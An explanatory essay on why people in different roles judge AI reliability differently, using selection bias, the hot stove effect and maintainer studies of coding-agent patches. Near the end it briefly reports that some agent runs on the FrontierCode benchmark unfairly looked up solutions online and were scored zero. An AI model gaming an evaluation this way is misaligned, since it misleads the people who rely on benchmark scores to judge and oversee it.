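# How an observer's role biases their judgment of AI reliability

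## The dispute over how reliable AI is, and who sees what

People judge how often AI gets things wrong from the outputs they see, which depend on their role. A programmer who hands whole projects to a coding agent sees different outputs from a volunteer who sorts bug reports for an open-source project or someone who asks a free app for a recipe. Role-dependent bias is the error that results when people assume the outputs they see are representative of all AI outputs. The ideas for analysing it come mostly from epidemiology, which has long dealt with unrepresentative samples, and from reliability engineering.

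In April 2026, Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI who later ran AI at Tesla, wrote on X of "a growing gap in understanding of AI capability". The Decoder's *LLMs crush coding and math but choke on casual questions* summarised his post as describing two groups. One group knew AI from ChatGPT's voice mode or its free tier, and judged it by the silly mistakes and hallucinations (false statements presented as fact) that they met there. The other used the newest models of the time for professional programming, mathematics and research, inside Codex and Claude Code, programs that let a model edit files and run commands by itself. Karpathy thought the two groups were talking past each other.

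Axios' *The three realities of AI* added a third camp. Doubters see glitchy chatbots and viral failures, power users run agents around the clock, and resisters understand AI, think they know where it is headed and want no part of it. Resisters can believe every success story and still object to AI, so the dispute over reliability is mainly between doubters and power users.

The doubters did see the failures they describe, and one famous example was not limited to a single neglected product. *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (2026) traces it to a Mastodon user named Kevin, who wanted to wash his car at a car wash 50 meters away and asked whether to walk or drive. Perplexity, ChatGPT, Claude and Mistral all told him to walk, which would leave the car at home. *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (July 2026) shows Gemini and DeepSeek making the same mistake and attributes it to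 the explicit distance, which leads the model to treat the prompt as a question about walking.

Many doubters also could not easily tell that they were using an old model. Willison (2026) pointed out on 10 April that ChatGPT's voice mode then ran on a GPT-4o-era model with knowledge ending in April 2024, although people expect an AI they can talk to will be the smartest one. OpenAI has since brought newer models to voice, but the model a user gets still depends on their plan, so people who say they asked ChatGPT may mean different models. In August 2026, according to Engadget's *ChatGPT* (2026), free accounts got only GPT-5.6 Luna, the smallest model of its family. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026) for 7 October list GPT-6 Luna for the free and cheapest plans, GPT-6 Sol for other subscribers, and GPT-6 Astra for the "Pro" reasoning option.

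Few US households pay for the better AI models. Illingworth (2026), in *Everyone Says They Use AI. Almost Nobody Pays For It*, cites a PNC Bank estimate, based on card data, that about 2% of US households have a generative AI subscription, and a Bank of America figure of about 3% of its own customers. Household card data don't include licences that employers buy, so the share of people with access to stronger models is probably a good deal larger.

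The power users also saw what they describe. In the passage Willison quotes, Karpathy describes Codex working for an hour to restructure an entire code base coherently, or finding and exploiting vulnerabilities in computer systems. He gives two reasons why progress has been concentrated in this kind of work. Code comes with automatic checks, such as tests that pass or fail, which reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for good outputs) can use directly. Business customers also pay more for this work, so the companies assign more people to it. If he is right, two people with the same subscription, one using it for code and the other for advice, could honestly report very different rates of improvement.

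His own use of AI was extreme. Axios reported that he said on a podcast that he spent 16 hours a day issuing commands to swarms of agents. Fortune (2026) reported in May that he had since joined the pretraining team at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude Code. He now sees a different set of outputs and has a different stake in them, though that does not make the April post wrong.

Telling doubters that they used the wrong version of a model is often fair, but the claim is also hard to check. Keverenge (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reported that when OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 in November 2026, early testers complained of unproductive loops, tasks abandoned halfway and confusing responses. OpenAI replied that some reviewers had missed last-minute improvements, though it granted that the user experience still needed work. Outsiders can't easily tell which of those failures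 remained in the finished product. Defenders can give this reply to almost any report of failure, and sceptics can dismiss almost any report of success by saying that the user didn't check closely enough.

### Why the question has no answer as asked

In *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), the US standards institute NIST uses an international standard's definition of reliability as the ability of an item to perform "as required, without failure", over a given time and "under given conditions". Reliability can't be measured until the requirement and the conditions are specified. According to *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026), a reliability claim needs a definition of failure, an operating envelope (who uses the system, on what inputs, with which tools) and evidence, which expires once those conditions materially change. In the argument between doubters and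 power users, each side would therefore need to name the model, the tasks, the user and the acceptance standard, meaning the level of performance that an observer requires.

"The model" has to mean the whole setup. *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* took up the car-wash question because its team's own product answered "drive" in a routine test, while every standalone model they tried answered "walk". The tasks matter because an errand and a code base have little in common. The user matters because people differ in how they phrase a request and what background they supply. *Bimodal AI Beliefs*, an essay about why opinions on AI split in two, considers a novice who tries a chatbot, catches it in an error and dismisses it as a "toy". The essay argues that whether the novice is wrong "depends on the questions they asked", because a wrong answer to a good question reveals a real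 limit, while a wrong answer to a badly formed one mostly shows that the model handles ambiguity poorly.

People apply different standards when judging whether an AI system is reliable. Pan and colleagues count a correct answer as a failure if it rests on invalid reasoning, and count it as reliable behaviour when a system detects a gap in its reasoning and passes the case to a human. Someone who just wants a quick answer might count the first case as a success and the second as a failure.

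A single average success rate can hide what a user cares about. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) measure consistency separately from accuracy. They run each task several times, take the share *p* of runs that succeed, and average (2*p* − 1)² over all the tasks. Two agents could each succeed 80% of the time on ten tasks and still get different consistency scores. If one always solves the same eight tasks and never the other two, it scores 1 on every task and so 1 overall. If the other solves each task in eight runs out of ten, it scores 0.36. A regular user of the first agent learns which two tasks not to give it, while a regular user of the second has to check everything and will probably call it unreliable.

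### The terms, at a parcel desk

Suppose a carrier delivers 10,000 parcels in a week and breaks the contents of 200. Its *failure rate*, the share of a stated set of tasks on which the result is wrong or unusable, is 2%. The *denominator* is the total number of attempts, here 10,000. Recipients notice 140 of the breakages, because they put the other 60 parcels away unopened to give as Christmas presents. Their *detection rate*, the share of errors that a given observer notices, is therefore 70%.

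All 140 broken parcels come back to the complaints desk, where the clerk hardly ever sees an intact one. If the clerk concludes that the carrier breaks nearly everything, the mistake is *selection bias*, an error that arises because what a person sees differs systematically from what their conclusion is about. The clerk has counted correctly, but nothing at the desk shows that the carrier handled 10,000 parcels.

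Pan and colleagues raise the same problem with AI incidents. Calculating a failure rate requires a record of exposure, such as miles driven, hours of work or calls to a tool, as well as a count of failures. They use incident stories to classify the causes of failure and decline to calculate rates from them. A video of a chatbot failing at an errand is good evidence that such mistakes happen, but very weak evidence of how often they happen.

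### What reaches each role

Observers of AI stand at different desks.

A novice usually sees a free model's answers to a few questions. *Bimodal AI Beliefs* describes a typical case in which someone hears big claims about AI and asks it trickier and trickier questions about a subject they know. They stop using it when they catch a wrong detail, so they never see the next version.

A power user (someone who uses the strongest available models heavily, usually with paid tools and practised habits) sees many outputs, mostly on tasks where earlier attempts went well. Power users may see more failures in a week than a novice sees in a year, but those failures come between long runs of useful work. People who got nothing from the tools have mostly stopped being power users.

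A maintainer, the person who decides which outside contributions an open-source project accepts, sees the bug reports and pull requests (proposed code changes) that strangers choose to send. Good AI-assisted work may arrive without any mention of AI, and maintainers never see private uses. So a maintainer can receive many worthless reports written with AI while the same tools serve other people well. A reviewer inside a company sees similar submissions, but from colleagues who have to answer for them.

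A red-teamer deliberately searches for inputs that make a system fail or misbehave, so the resulting record consists mostly of failures. It can show that a failure is possible and how to produce it, but it provides little evidence of how often ordinary users will encounter it.

Employees of AI laboratories see models before the public does, including some that are never released, and work with people who know the models' quirks. When an employee and a customer disagree about reliability, the employee may simply be describing a model some months newer than the customer's.

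A company that holds the usage logs knows how many times its own service was used, which the complaints clerk does not. But the logs record requests and outputs and seldom what happened next, so the company often can't tell whether a user who closed the window got what they needed or gave up.

### Three ways a role can change the verdict

A person's role can change which AI outputs they see, which errors they notice, and which of those errors they count as failures. For example, a model might draft a legal memo with one invented citation. A lawyer at another firm never sees the memo. A junior lawyer who reads it without looking up the cases finds nothing wrong. A colleague who looks them up finds the fake citation, and a partner who only wanted a rough first draft deletes it and doesn't consider it a failure.

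Strictly speaking, only differences in what people see count as selection. *Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data* explains that *selection bias* in descriptive epidemiology traditionally means systematic error in choosing a representative sample. Causal inference uses the term more narrowly, for cases where both the exposure and the outcome affect who gets into the sample. A maintainer's inbox fits even the narrower definition, because whether a patch arrives depends both on whether AI made it easy to write and on whether the result looked good enough to send.

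The distinction matters in practice because a better sample doesn't help a reader who cannot spot a false citation, and more data cannot settle whether a rough draft with one fake case in it is acceptable. The effects can also work in opposite directions. *Bimodal AI Beliefs* suggests that heavy users get better at noticing hallucinations but also more willing to forgive them, so the person who detects more failures may well report fewer. What one observer fails to notice also changes what the next one sees, as with the 60 unopened presents that never reached the complaints desk.

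### Whether this is bias at all

One can reasonably argue that most disagreement between roles involves no bias. The novice says that a voice app got an errand wrong, the engineer says that an agent restructured a code base, and both are right about their own tasks. On this view, the mistake occurs only when one of them generalizes from those tasks to AI as a whole.

Epidemiologists have a version of the same argument. IARC, the World Health Organization's cancer research agency, warns that people often confuse selection bias with a lack of representativeness, citing the classic study of smoking and lung cancer in British doctors. The doctors were far from a random sample of the population, but the link between smoking and cancer was real. *Quantifying and adjusting for selection biases* likewise says that an unrepresentative sample limits a conclusion only when its estimate does not hold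 for the wider group.

This helps correct the habit of treating doubters as merely ignorant. But the finding about doctors applied to other people because smoking harms everyone's lungs in much the same way. Nobody should have used the same doctors to estimate what share of Britons smoked. A failure rate is more like that share, because it depends on the mix of tasks, models and users, so the rate seen in one role is a poor guide to the rate in another. Yet people in this dispute constantly generalise, usually making claims about AI as a whole and seldom about one voice mode in April 2026.

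The rival view also assumes that people in each role report correctly on their own tasks. But the junior who read the memo would have sincerely, though mistakenly, reported that it was fine.

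## How a fair-minded observer gets a wrong failure rate

An observer of AI can count failures accurately and still be badly wrong about how often a system fails, and people often don't notice this error. *Data in context* (2021), a paper on decisions in factories, reports a finding by the psychologist Klaus Fiedler that people draw good conclusions from the sample in front of them but are bad at judging whether it is representative. The paper gives the example of operators in a chocolate factory who look for misshapen bars only after a machine has stopped. They learn a good deal about bars made around a stoppage and very little about the rest.

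### When failures and successes reach the observer at different rates

If an AI system produces 2,000 outputs and 100 of them fail, its failure rate is 5%. Suppose a reviewer sees only the outputs that colleagues send over. They send 60% of the failures, because those tend to look odd, and 5% of the successes. The reviewer then sees 60 failures and 95 successes, a failure rate of about 39%.

The general rule uses odds, meaning the ratio of failures to successes:

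odds of failure among outputs seen = true odds of failure × (chance of seeing a failure ÷ chance of seeing a success)

The true odds of failure are 100 to 1,900, or 1 to 19. The reviewer is 12 times as likely to see any given failure as any given success (60% ÷ 5%), so the odds among the outputs the reviewer sees are 12 to 19. That is 12 failures in every 31 outputs, or 39% again. This calculation is Bayes' theorem in odds form.

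The share of failures among the outputs a reviewer sees depends on the ratio of the two chances, not on their size. If colleagues sent 6% of the failures and 0.5% of the successes, the reviewer would see a tenth as many outputs, and about 39% of them would still be failures. Handling thousands of cases therefore gives the reviewer a more precise estimate of that 39%, but no more information about the 5% failure rate among all outputs.

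The filter can also favor successes. If an enthusiast posts 60% of their successes and 5% of their failures, followers are 12 times as likely to see any given success as any given failure. The table shows the failure rate each observer would find at three true failure rates, and includes a user who sees every output but notices only 30% of the errors.

| True failure rate | Reviewer | Enthusiast's follower | User who notices 30% of errors |
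| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 10.8% | 0.08% | 0.3% |
| 5% | 38.7% | 0.4% | 1.5% |
| 20% | 75% | 2.0% | 6% |

The reviewer also underestimates the pace of improvement. When the true failure rate falls by three quarters, from 20% to 5%, the share of failures among the cases that reach the reviewer drops by only about half. A reviewer who complains that the new version is "only somewhat better" may be describing those cases accurately.

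The user in the last column makes a different mistake. They notice only 30 of the 100 failures and count the other 70 as successes, so all 2,000 outputs stay in the sample and the measured failure rate is 1.5%. If they also mistook 2% of the good outputs for failures, their count would rise to 68, or 3.4%. That is closer to the true rate, but more than half of the failures they counted would be false alarms.

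Failures may not show up even in a complete record. *MonitrLLM* (2026) describes a pilot study that collected chatbot transcripts and users' reports of how the conversations went. One participant sent 16 follow-ups, rated the conversation 4 out of 5, and noted that about 10% of the content was inaccurate, including some citations. Nothing in the transcript pointed to a failure, so an analyst who had only the transcript would probably have counted the conversation as a success.

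Missed errors and uneven filtering can partly offset each other. If the reviewer with 60 failures to review notices 70% of the failures, they count 42 out of 155, or 27%. They would have to miss 87% of the failures to arrive at the true rate of 5%.

Seeing only some of a system's outputs does not bias an observer's estimate of its failure rate if failures and successes are equally likely to reach them. A reviewer who receives every twentieth output, whatever it looks like, still gets the rate right, apart from chance variation. Telling people how their sample was selected can also help, according to research that *Data in context* cites. An observer who knew how likely a failure and a success each were to reach them could calculate the true failure rate from the rate they saw.

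### One vote per output or one vote per person

Doctors and researchers have long disagreed about the outlook for people with schizophrenia, alcoholism or opiate addiction, partly because doctors meet the people who are ill now, while researchers more often try to follow everyone who ever falls ill. The longer an illness lasts, the more likely a doctor is to meet the person who has it. Psychiatric researchers have called this the *clinician's illusion* since the 1980s.

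Suppose that each year 90 people develop a form of an illness that lasts a month and 10 develop one that lasts ten years. Once the number of patients stabilizes, a doctor will see about 7 or 8 people with the short form and 100 with the long one on an average day. About 93% of current patients are then long-term cases, although 90% of those who fall ill recover within a month. A doctor who judges the illness by these patients will describe the clinic correctly but underestimate a newly diagnosed person's chance of a quick recovery. *More Treatment, but Not Less Anxiety and Mood Disorders* describes the same pattern in those conditions: most cases at any one time are chronic or recurrent, even though far more people have only one or two episodes in their lives.

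Imagine an AI system with 90 light users, who each make 2 requests and see 20% of them fail, and 10 heavy users, who each make 200 and see 5% fail. The light users make 180 requests, of which 36 fail. The heavy users make 2,000, of which 100 fail. Altogether, 136 of 2,180 requests fail, or 6.2%. But if each of the 100 users reports their own failure rate, the average of their rates is 18.5%.

Both numbers are correct. Assuming everyone counts properly, a company that divides failures by requests would get 6.2%, and a pollster who asked each user would get 18.5%. An engineer planning capacity for handling errors needs the 6.2%. Someone who wants to know what a new customer is likely to experience should look at the light users' 20%, and the company's large log won't help much unless the company separates out those users.

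Real usage is very uneven, though less so than in this example, where the top tenth makes 92% of the requests. Hollick reports in *The asymmetry of token consumption* that the top 10% of users of Cursor, an AI code editor, used nearly two-thirds of its tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) over four weeks. If the heavy users in the example made two-thirds of the requests, the average over outputs would be 10%. The gap between heavy and light use seems to be growing among businesses. *The gap is widening between corporate AI adopters and laggards* (Capelouto, 2026) cites OpenAI data in which the top tenth of firms produced 8.3 times as many output tokens per user in June as firms in the middle, up from 2.6 times in January.

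The invented gap of 15 percentage points between heavy and light users' failure rates is probably too big for one chatbot. Anthropic (2026) compared people who had signed up for Claude at least six months earlier with newer users, and found that the longer-standing users' conversations were about 5 points more likely to succeed. The difference was about 3 points within the same tasks and 4 with further controls. The study measured how long people had had an account, not how much they used it, and Claude itself judged which conversations succeeded. Still, if light users saw 10% failures and heavy users 5%, with two-thirds of requests coming from heavy users, the average failure rate would be 6.7% over outputs and 9.5% over people. That difference is real but too small to start a public dispute.

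Greater volume can make a system look worse. In the *MonitrLLM* data, 61.5% of conversations had at least one follow-up prompt, and users reported failure in 30% of those, against 12% of conversations with a single exchange. That puts the failure rate at about 23% of all conversations. If we assume, for illustration, that conversations with follow-ups averaged five prompts, about 28% of all prompts would belong to failed conversations. Someone who judges an afternoon by how they spent the time will therefore remember more failure than someone who counts finished conversations, much as a doctor sees more chronic illness.

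This discrepancy disappears when everyone has the same failure rate, or when everyone makes the same number of requests. More data doesn't remove it, since the company could log two billion requests and still find that 6.2% of them failed.

### The hot stove effect

People decide how much more to use a system after seeing how well it works, although we have so far treated their experience as fixed in advance. These decisions produce errors in their estimates of its failure rate even when the system works equally well for everybody.

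Suppose 100 newcomers try a system that fails on 20% of tasks. Twenty of them see their first task fail, leave, and conclude that it always fails. The other 80 give it 20 more tasks, and each sees about 4 failures in 21 tasks, a rate of 19%. On average, the 100 newcomers believe the system fails on about 35% of tasks.

The newcomers' pooled record is accurate, since 340 of their 1,700 tasks failed, which is exactly 20%. But each of the 20 people who left has seen only one task, and because they don't intend to try again, nothing will correct their impression.

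Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, named this the *hot stove effect*, after Mark Twain's remark that a cat that has sat on a hot stove lid will never sit on a cold one either. People who overrate an option keep choosing it and discover their mistake, but people who underrate it stay away and so don't find out. Denrell and March showed that learners who repeat what worked become biased against options that look worse at first than they are, particularly novel and risky ones. They also found that slower or less precise learning weakens this effect but makes people stick longer with options that really are bad. A newcomer who gives every disappointing tool another month will occasionally find that one is better than it seemed, but will often spend the month on a bad tool.

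Denrell (2005) later applied the idea to impressions of other people in *Why Most People Disapprove of Me*. He argued that bad first impressions last longer than good ones because we avoid people we dislike, but that they are more likely to change when we have to meet those people anyway. By the same reasoning, someone whose employer has built a chatbot into their email program is more likely to revise a poor first opinion than someone who deleted a chatbot app.

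#### Denrell's two-period model

The effect can appear even when people don't quit altogether. *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* (Denrell, 2024) describes a model in which a learner first tries an option *k* times and averages the results, where higher numbers are better. The learner then tries it *n* more times, with *n* depending on that first average, and finally averages all the results.

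In his example, the true mean is 0 and results have a standard deviation of 1. The learner tries the option twice. If the average is above 0, they try it ten more times, and otherwise once more. The mean final belief is −0.141, and 58.7% of learners end up with a belief below 0.

For example, one learner's first two results might average +1 and another's −1. If later samples average about 0, the lucky learner, who takes ten more, ends up near 2 ÷ 12, or +0.17. The unlucky learner takes only one more and ends up near −2 ÷ 3, or −0.67. Their errors started out the same size, but the unlucky learner's is now four times as large.

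In the final average, a first impression based on *k* results has a weight of *w* = *k* ÷ (*k* + *n*), where *n* is the number of later results. Later results average out to the true mean, *u*, so the expected error is the average of *w* × (first average − *u*), which is the covariance between *w* and the first average. If a better start leads to more samples, *w* is smaller after good starts and larger after bad ones, so the covariance is negative.

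By Denrell's Theorem 1, whatever the distribution of results, the expected final belief is below the true mean if the number of further samples strictly increases with the first average, and above it if the number strictly decreases. So someone who investigates further only when things look bad will on average end up with too favourable a view. By his Theorem 2, when results are spread symmetrically around a single peak, most learners' final beliefs err in the direction of the bias. A third theorem establishes the same problem for learners who give recent results more weight.

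With the cut-off at the true mean of 0, and *h* or *l* further samples after a good or a bad start, the bias is

−*σ*√*k* (*h* − *l*) ÷ [√(2π) (*k* + *l*)(*k* + *h*)]

where *σ* is the standard deviation of individual results. Results five times as variable give a bias five times as large, −0.705. But a learner who tried the option 20 times before deciding, instead of twice, would have a bias of only −0.025. The bias disappears completely if the learner fixes the number of trials in advance, and it fades as the samples grow.

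#### Other ways of stopping and choosing

The newcomers above left only if their first task failed. If they instead quit after the system's first failure, whenever it came, they would on average believe the failure rate was about 40% when it was really 20%, according to a formula in *Are sample means in multi-armed bandits positively or negatively biased?* (Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo, 2019). About 59% of them would quit within four tasks and so overestimate the failure rate.

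The same formula applies to the opposite habit, stopping at the first success. Someone who retries a prompt until it works once and then reports the score will, on average, report a success rate of about 40% when the true rate is 20%.

Comparing tools can also make them all look less reliable than they are. Suppose two chatbots each succeed 80% of the time, and a newcomer gives each of them one task, then gives a third task to whichever did better (or to the first chatbot if they tie). *Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias* (Nie, Tian and colleagues, 2017) gives formulas which imply that the newcomer will on average record success rates of 73.6% for the first and 78.4% for the second. This happens because a chatbot with a lucky start is more likely to get another task, which tends to lower its average, while an unlucky start is less likely to be followed by a task that could raise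 it.

But if the newcomer then reports only the winner's score, the error can switch direction, because people tend to pick whichever tool had the luckiest run. According to Shin and colleagues, sampling more after good results makes an option look worse on average, while stopping on a good result or picking the apparent best makes it look better. When people do all three, the overall bias can go either way.

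### Whether careful reasoning fixes it

The hot stove effect can bias even a careful person who knows that one failed task doesn't mean a system always fails.

Denrell examined this with Bayesian learners, who start from a prior (a set of plausible values, each with a probability) and revise it by the correct amount as evidence comes in. Averaged over all learners and all the values the prior allows, their final estimate equals the prior's mean, so there is no bias on average (Theorem 4). This holds however the learners decide when to look again. A rational learner can't predict whether the next evidence will raise or lower their estimate, because if they could, they would already have adjusted it.

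Yet Theorem 5 shows that when the prior and the results both follow normal distributions, and better impressions lead to more sampling, most Bayesian learners still end up with estimates that are too low. Denrell simulated the earlier schedule of two trials, followed by ten more after a good impression or one more after a bad one. When the results had the same variance as the prior, 53.4% of learners finished with a belief below the prior mean of 0. When the results had five times that variance, 57.7% did. The average belief is still correct because the pessimists hold mild opinions based on small samples, while the fewer optimists hold stronger opinions based on large ones.

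That average is of limited use in an argument about one particular system, because it is taken over many possible systems and assumes that the learners' prior matches how good those systems really are. For a given system, even a Bayesian's expected belief can be far from the true value. In Denrell's example, an option has a true value of 5 and the learner's prior centres on 0. If the prior and the noise are equally variable, the learner's belief after one observation will average 2.5.

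What the newcomers believe beforehand affects how far their estimates end up from the true 20% failure rate. If they start by treating every failure rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely, those who leave after one failure estimate a 67% failure rate instead of 100%, but the group's average estimate falls only from 35% to 31%. If they start with information worth ten earlier tasks, two of them failures, the average is 21%. Reliable prior information seems to provide most of the protection against this error, but someone opening a chatbot for the first time usually doesn't have it.

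### Do bad starts drive people away from AI?

The hot stove effect occurs only if people use AI less after it fails them, and the evidence that they do is mixed. In *Emotional Strain and Frustration in LLM Interactions in Software Engineering* (2025), 13 of 62 respondents said they lost motivation when a model failed to help, and some of those gave up on the model or stopped the task. Another 48 carried on unaffected. If only a fifth of the newcomers whose first task failed had left, and the rest had continued like everyone else, the average estimate of the failure rate would have been 23%, much closer to the true 20%.

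*How Students (Really) Use ChatGPT* (2025) found that students who met unintended or inconsistent answers were far less likely to stop using ChatGPT. This may be partly because students who stay longer have more chances to meet a bad answer. But students also reworked their prompts and tested the system after it went wrong, so at least some failures led to more use.

Many people stop using an AI tool soon after trying it. In *Real-World Adoption, Use, and Governance of an LLM-Based Electronic Health Record Search* (2026), 450 of 753 first-time users of a hospital tool, or 59.8%, came back the following month. We can't tell from this how many of the others had a bad experience, and some may just have had no more records to search. *State of AI* (2026), which draws on traffic through OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many companies' models, found that most groups of new users shrank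 quickly, except for a few whose work suited the model. People who leave one model on such a service often move to another, so this is weaker evidence of their opinion of AI in general.

This mechanism also has limits in experiments. In *The road not taken*, Vanlooy, Harris and colleagues (2026) had about 300 people in each of two experiments draw balls from two identical bags. The early draws came mostly from one bag, which led people to think that the bags differed. Participants then made 84 free choices. The false belief faded when they were trying to win points, but it persisted when they were trying to avoid losing points and losses were rare. In that case, they still estimated a difference of 7 percentage points between the bags, compared with about 9 at the start. The experiments did not involve AI, but they suggest that people who mainly fear an embarrassing mistake may hold on to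 a bad first impression of a chatbot longer than people hoping to save time.

AI systems also get better, which makes an old impression more misleading. In *Patterns of choice adaptation in dynamic risky environments*, Konstantinidis, Harman and Gonzalez (2022) had 525 people choose 100 times between a safe button worth 250 points and a risky one worth either 0 or 500. For some, the chance of getting 500 rose steadily from 1% to 100%, and for others it fell from 100%. After the halfway point, people who saw only the result of their own choice picked the better button 44% of the time if the risky one had been improving and 67% if it had been getting worse.

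Showing people what the other button would have paid changed these figures to 52% and 64%. The gap shrank from 23 points to 12 but didn't close, so the hot stove effect can't be the only reason people are slow to notice improvement. Hearing about other people's good results with AI would probably help those who gave up on it update their view of it, but not completely.

A new model can prompt people to look again. *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* (Zhu, Rzeszotarski and Mimno, 2026) examined chat logs from 7,955 users in 2023 and 2024. People settled into habitual ways of phrasing requests within a few sessions, and those who varied their phrasing more at first tended to stay longer. When users moved from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, they began experimenting again. The logs can't establish cause, and the study excluded anyone with three sessions or fewer, the people most likely to have quit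 after a bad start.

### What novices, power users and reviewers should get wrong

Novices have small samples, so the hot stove effect should affect them most and raise their estimates of the failure rate. But they can only leave over a failure that they notice. If the same 100 newcomers face the same 20% failure rate but notice only 30% of errors, 6 leave after the first task, convinced that the system always fails. The other 94 count failures in about 6% of their tasks. The average belief is 11%, well below the true rate. There would probably be a small group of novices who think AI is useless and a much larger group who trust it too much, so a survey average would describe neither group.

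Power users have enough experience to correct for an unlucky start, so their estimates for the tasks they do every day should be close if they check the outputs. They go wrong mainly when they estimate failure rates for light users or for tasks they gave up on long ago. Someone who stopped asking for legal citations after getting an invented one in 2024 may have a current estimate for code but a two-year-old estimate for law.

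Power users can also become too optimistic for a while if they try several models and keep the one that does best. If a user tries five models ten times each, and every model really fails 20% of the time, the model with the best record will have an average failure rate of about 7% in those trials. With continued use, its observed failure rate will rise towards 20%.

For reviewers, the main source of bias should be the filter on which cases reach them. It doesn't weaken with experience, because the same colleagues keep sending the same kinds of cases. Reviewers are less exposed to the hot stove effect, since submissions keep arriving regardless of what they thought of the last one. If they examine more work from a tool that started badly, Theorem 1 even implies a bias in the tool's favour. Reviewers who can refuse submissions are more exposed. A maintainer who bans AI-written contributions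 after a bad month will see few later ones that are disclosed as AI-written, and may still be judging by that month years afterwards.

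## Experiments in which different judges assess the same outputs

A maintainer who bans AI-written contributions and a programmer who relies on AI have mostly seen different code, so we can't infer from their disagreement whether they would judge the same code differently. Researchers can test this by giving several judges identical outputs. This removes differences in which outputs each judge sees, so any remaining disagreement must come from what each judge notices, what each will accept, or inconsistency in their judgments.

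### Automated tests against maintainers

SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of 500 real issues from 12 open-source projects. A model writes a fix for each issue, and an automated grader runs tests to decide whether the fix works. In March 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, compared the grader's verdicts with those of four active maintainers of three of the projects (scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest). The maintainers reviewed 296 pull requests from five models, the oldest released in mid-2024 and the newest in late 2025. Nobody told them whether a person or an AI had written each one. They either accepted it or asked for changes, much as they would at work.

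As a control, the maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged, and they accepted only 68% of them. Some of the rejected AI patches would therefore have failed whoever wrote them. On average, the maintainers rated the human changes as 90% of the way to being mergeable, so most of the rejections of human changes were presumably about finishing touches. Reviewing old issues without the usual automatic checks may also have contributed.

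To allow for this, METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%. A model whose patches the maintainers accepted 34% of the time would score 34 ÷ 68, or 50%. The grader's scores stay the same, because all the human changes pass its tests. On average, the grader's scores were 35 percentage points higher than the maintainers' before the adjustment and 24 points higher after it. These gaps imply that about 58% of the models' patches passed the tests, while the maintainers accepted about 23%.

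The 68% comes from a sample of only 47 changes, and METR's margins of error don't include the resulting uncertainty. The true figure could plausibly lie between 54% and 80%, which would put the gap between about 16 and 29 points. The gap also varied by project, from 18 points for scikit-learn to 43 for pytest. Only one maintainer reviewed the pytest patches, so the gap there may reflect either the project's strictness or that reviewer's.

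METR assumed that maintainers would have rejected every patch that failed the tests. That seems fair, because among the failed patches that were checked, the grader had rejected a valid fix for only 1 of 27 issues.

The maintainers gave a main reason for each rejection. Some patches didn't solve the issue, had bugs, or broke other code, and the tests had missed these faults. Others worked but were verbose or ignored the project's conventions, which are standards the tests don't check. The mix of these two kinds of disagreement changed from model to model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed many more tests than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also complained more often that its test-passing patches didn't work. With Claude Opus 4, many patches that would previously have failed the tests failed only on quality.

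The tests and the maintainers even ranked some models differently. METR estimated each model's time horizon, the length of task (in the time a skilled person would need) that it completes half the time. GPT-5's horizon was longer than Opus 4's when judged by the tests (39 minutes to 35) but shorter when judged by the maintainers (2 minutes to 4), probably because GPT-5 wrote messier code. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the newest model, had a horizon of 50 minutes by the tests and 8 minutes by the maintainers' decisions. These estimates extrapolate beyond the lengths of most of the tasks, so METR is more confident that there is a large gap than it is in the exact numbers. It is less confident in its finding that maintainers' acceptance rose more slowly than test scores, because the evidence is weaker when only models that led the field at release are counted.

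METR doesn't claim that the models couldn't write mergeable code. Each had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human contributors usually revise their code after a review. Better prompting could probably have fixed many of the quality problems. A programmer who gives an agent repeated feedback might well get good code from a model whose first draft a maintainer would reject.

OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* (2026) argued in February, shortly before METR's study, that the benchmark has flawed tests and that its tasks have leaked into models' training data. Leaks make the scores a poor guide to how a model handles new work, but they matter less for METR's comparison because both judges assessed the same patches.

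### Writing down the maintainer's standard

*Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026), from Cognition, the company that makes the coding agent Devin, describes a benchmark of 150 tasks drawn from 36 open-source projects. Maintainers of those projects spent more than 40 hours on each task and wrote down what they would require before merging a solution. A solution that fails any requirement classed as a "blocker" scores zero. The other requirements, such as readability, only raise or lower the score.

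In one task, Claude Opus 4.8 was asked to add a function that would print all of a program's warnings. For warnings longer than one line, it used the function for the first line and printed the rest the old way. The program's output is the same either way, but this is a blocker under the maintainer's requirements because a later change to the function would affect only the first line of those warnings. Someone who ran the program would call the patch a success and the maintainer would call it a failure, even though neither had overlooked anything.

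Opus 4.8 led the first results in June 2026, with 34.3% on the main set's 100 tasks and 13.4% on the 50 hardest. By October, Claude Opus 5.5 had reached 54.6% on version 1.1. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, that version gives a score of zero to runs that unfairly looked up solutions online.

Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) then introduced larger tasks with 43% more blockers. Opus 5.5's score fell to 45.5%, and Kimi K3, a Chinese model, fell from 44.2% to 17.7%. Kimi trailed Opus by 10 points on the older version and 28 on the newer one, so two people who each knew only one version would disagree about how far behind it was. Cognition changed the tasks as well as the criteria, so we can't attribute the whole drop to a stricter standard.

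In these scores, a solution that clears every blocker still loses points for lesser faults, so at least 45.5% of Opus 5.5's solutions, and probably more, clear every blocker. Maintainers looked at each solution for METR, but here they set the criteria in advance, and a mixture of tests and language models applied them.

Cognition sells coding agents, so it has an interest in how people measure them. Its *Introducing SWE-2* (2026) used FrontierCode to advertise its own model, which scored 50.0%, "within one point of Fable 5.1 while being 64% cheaper". Cognition keeps FrontierCode's tasks private to stop them leaking, which makes the criteria hard for outsiders to check. But it also published SWE-2's score on the newer version of FrontierCode, which was only 23.9%.

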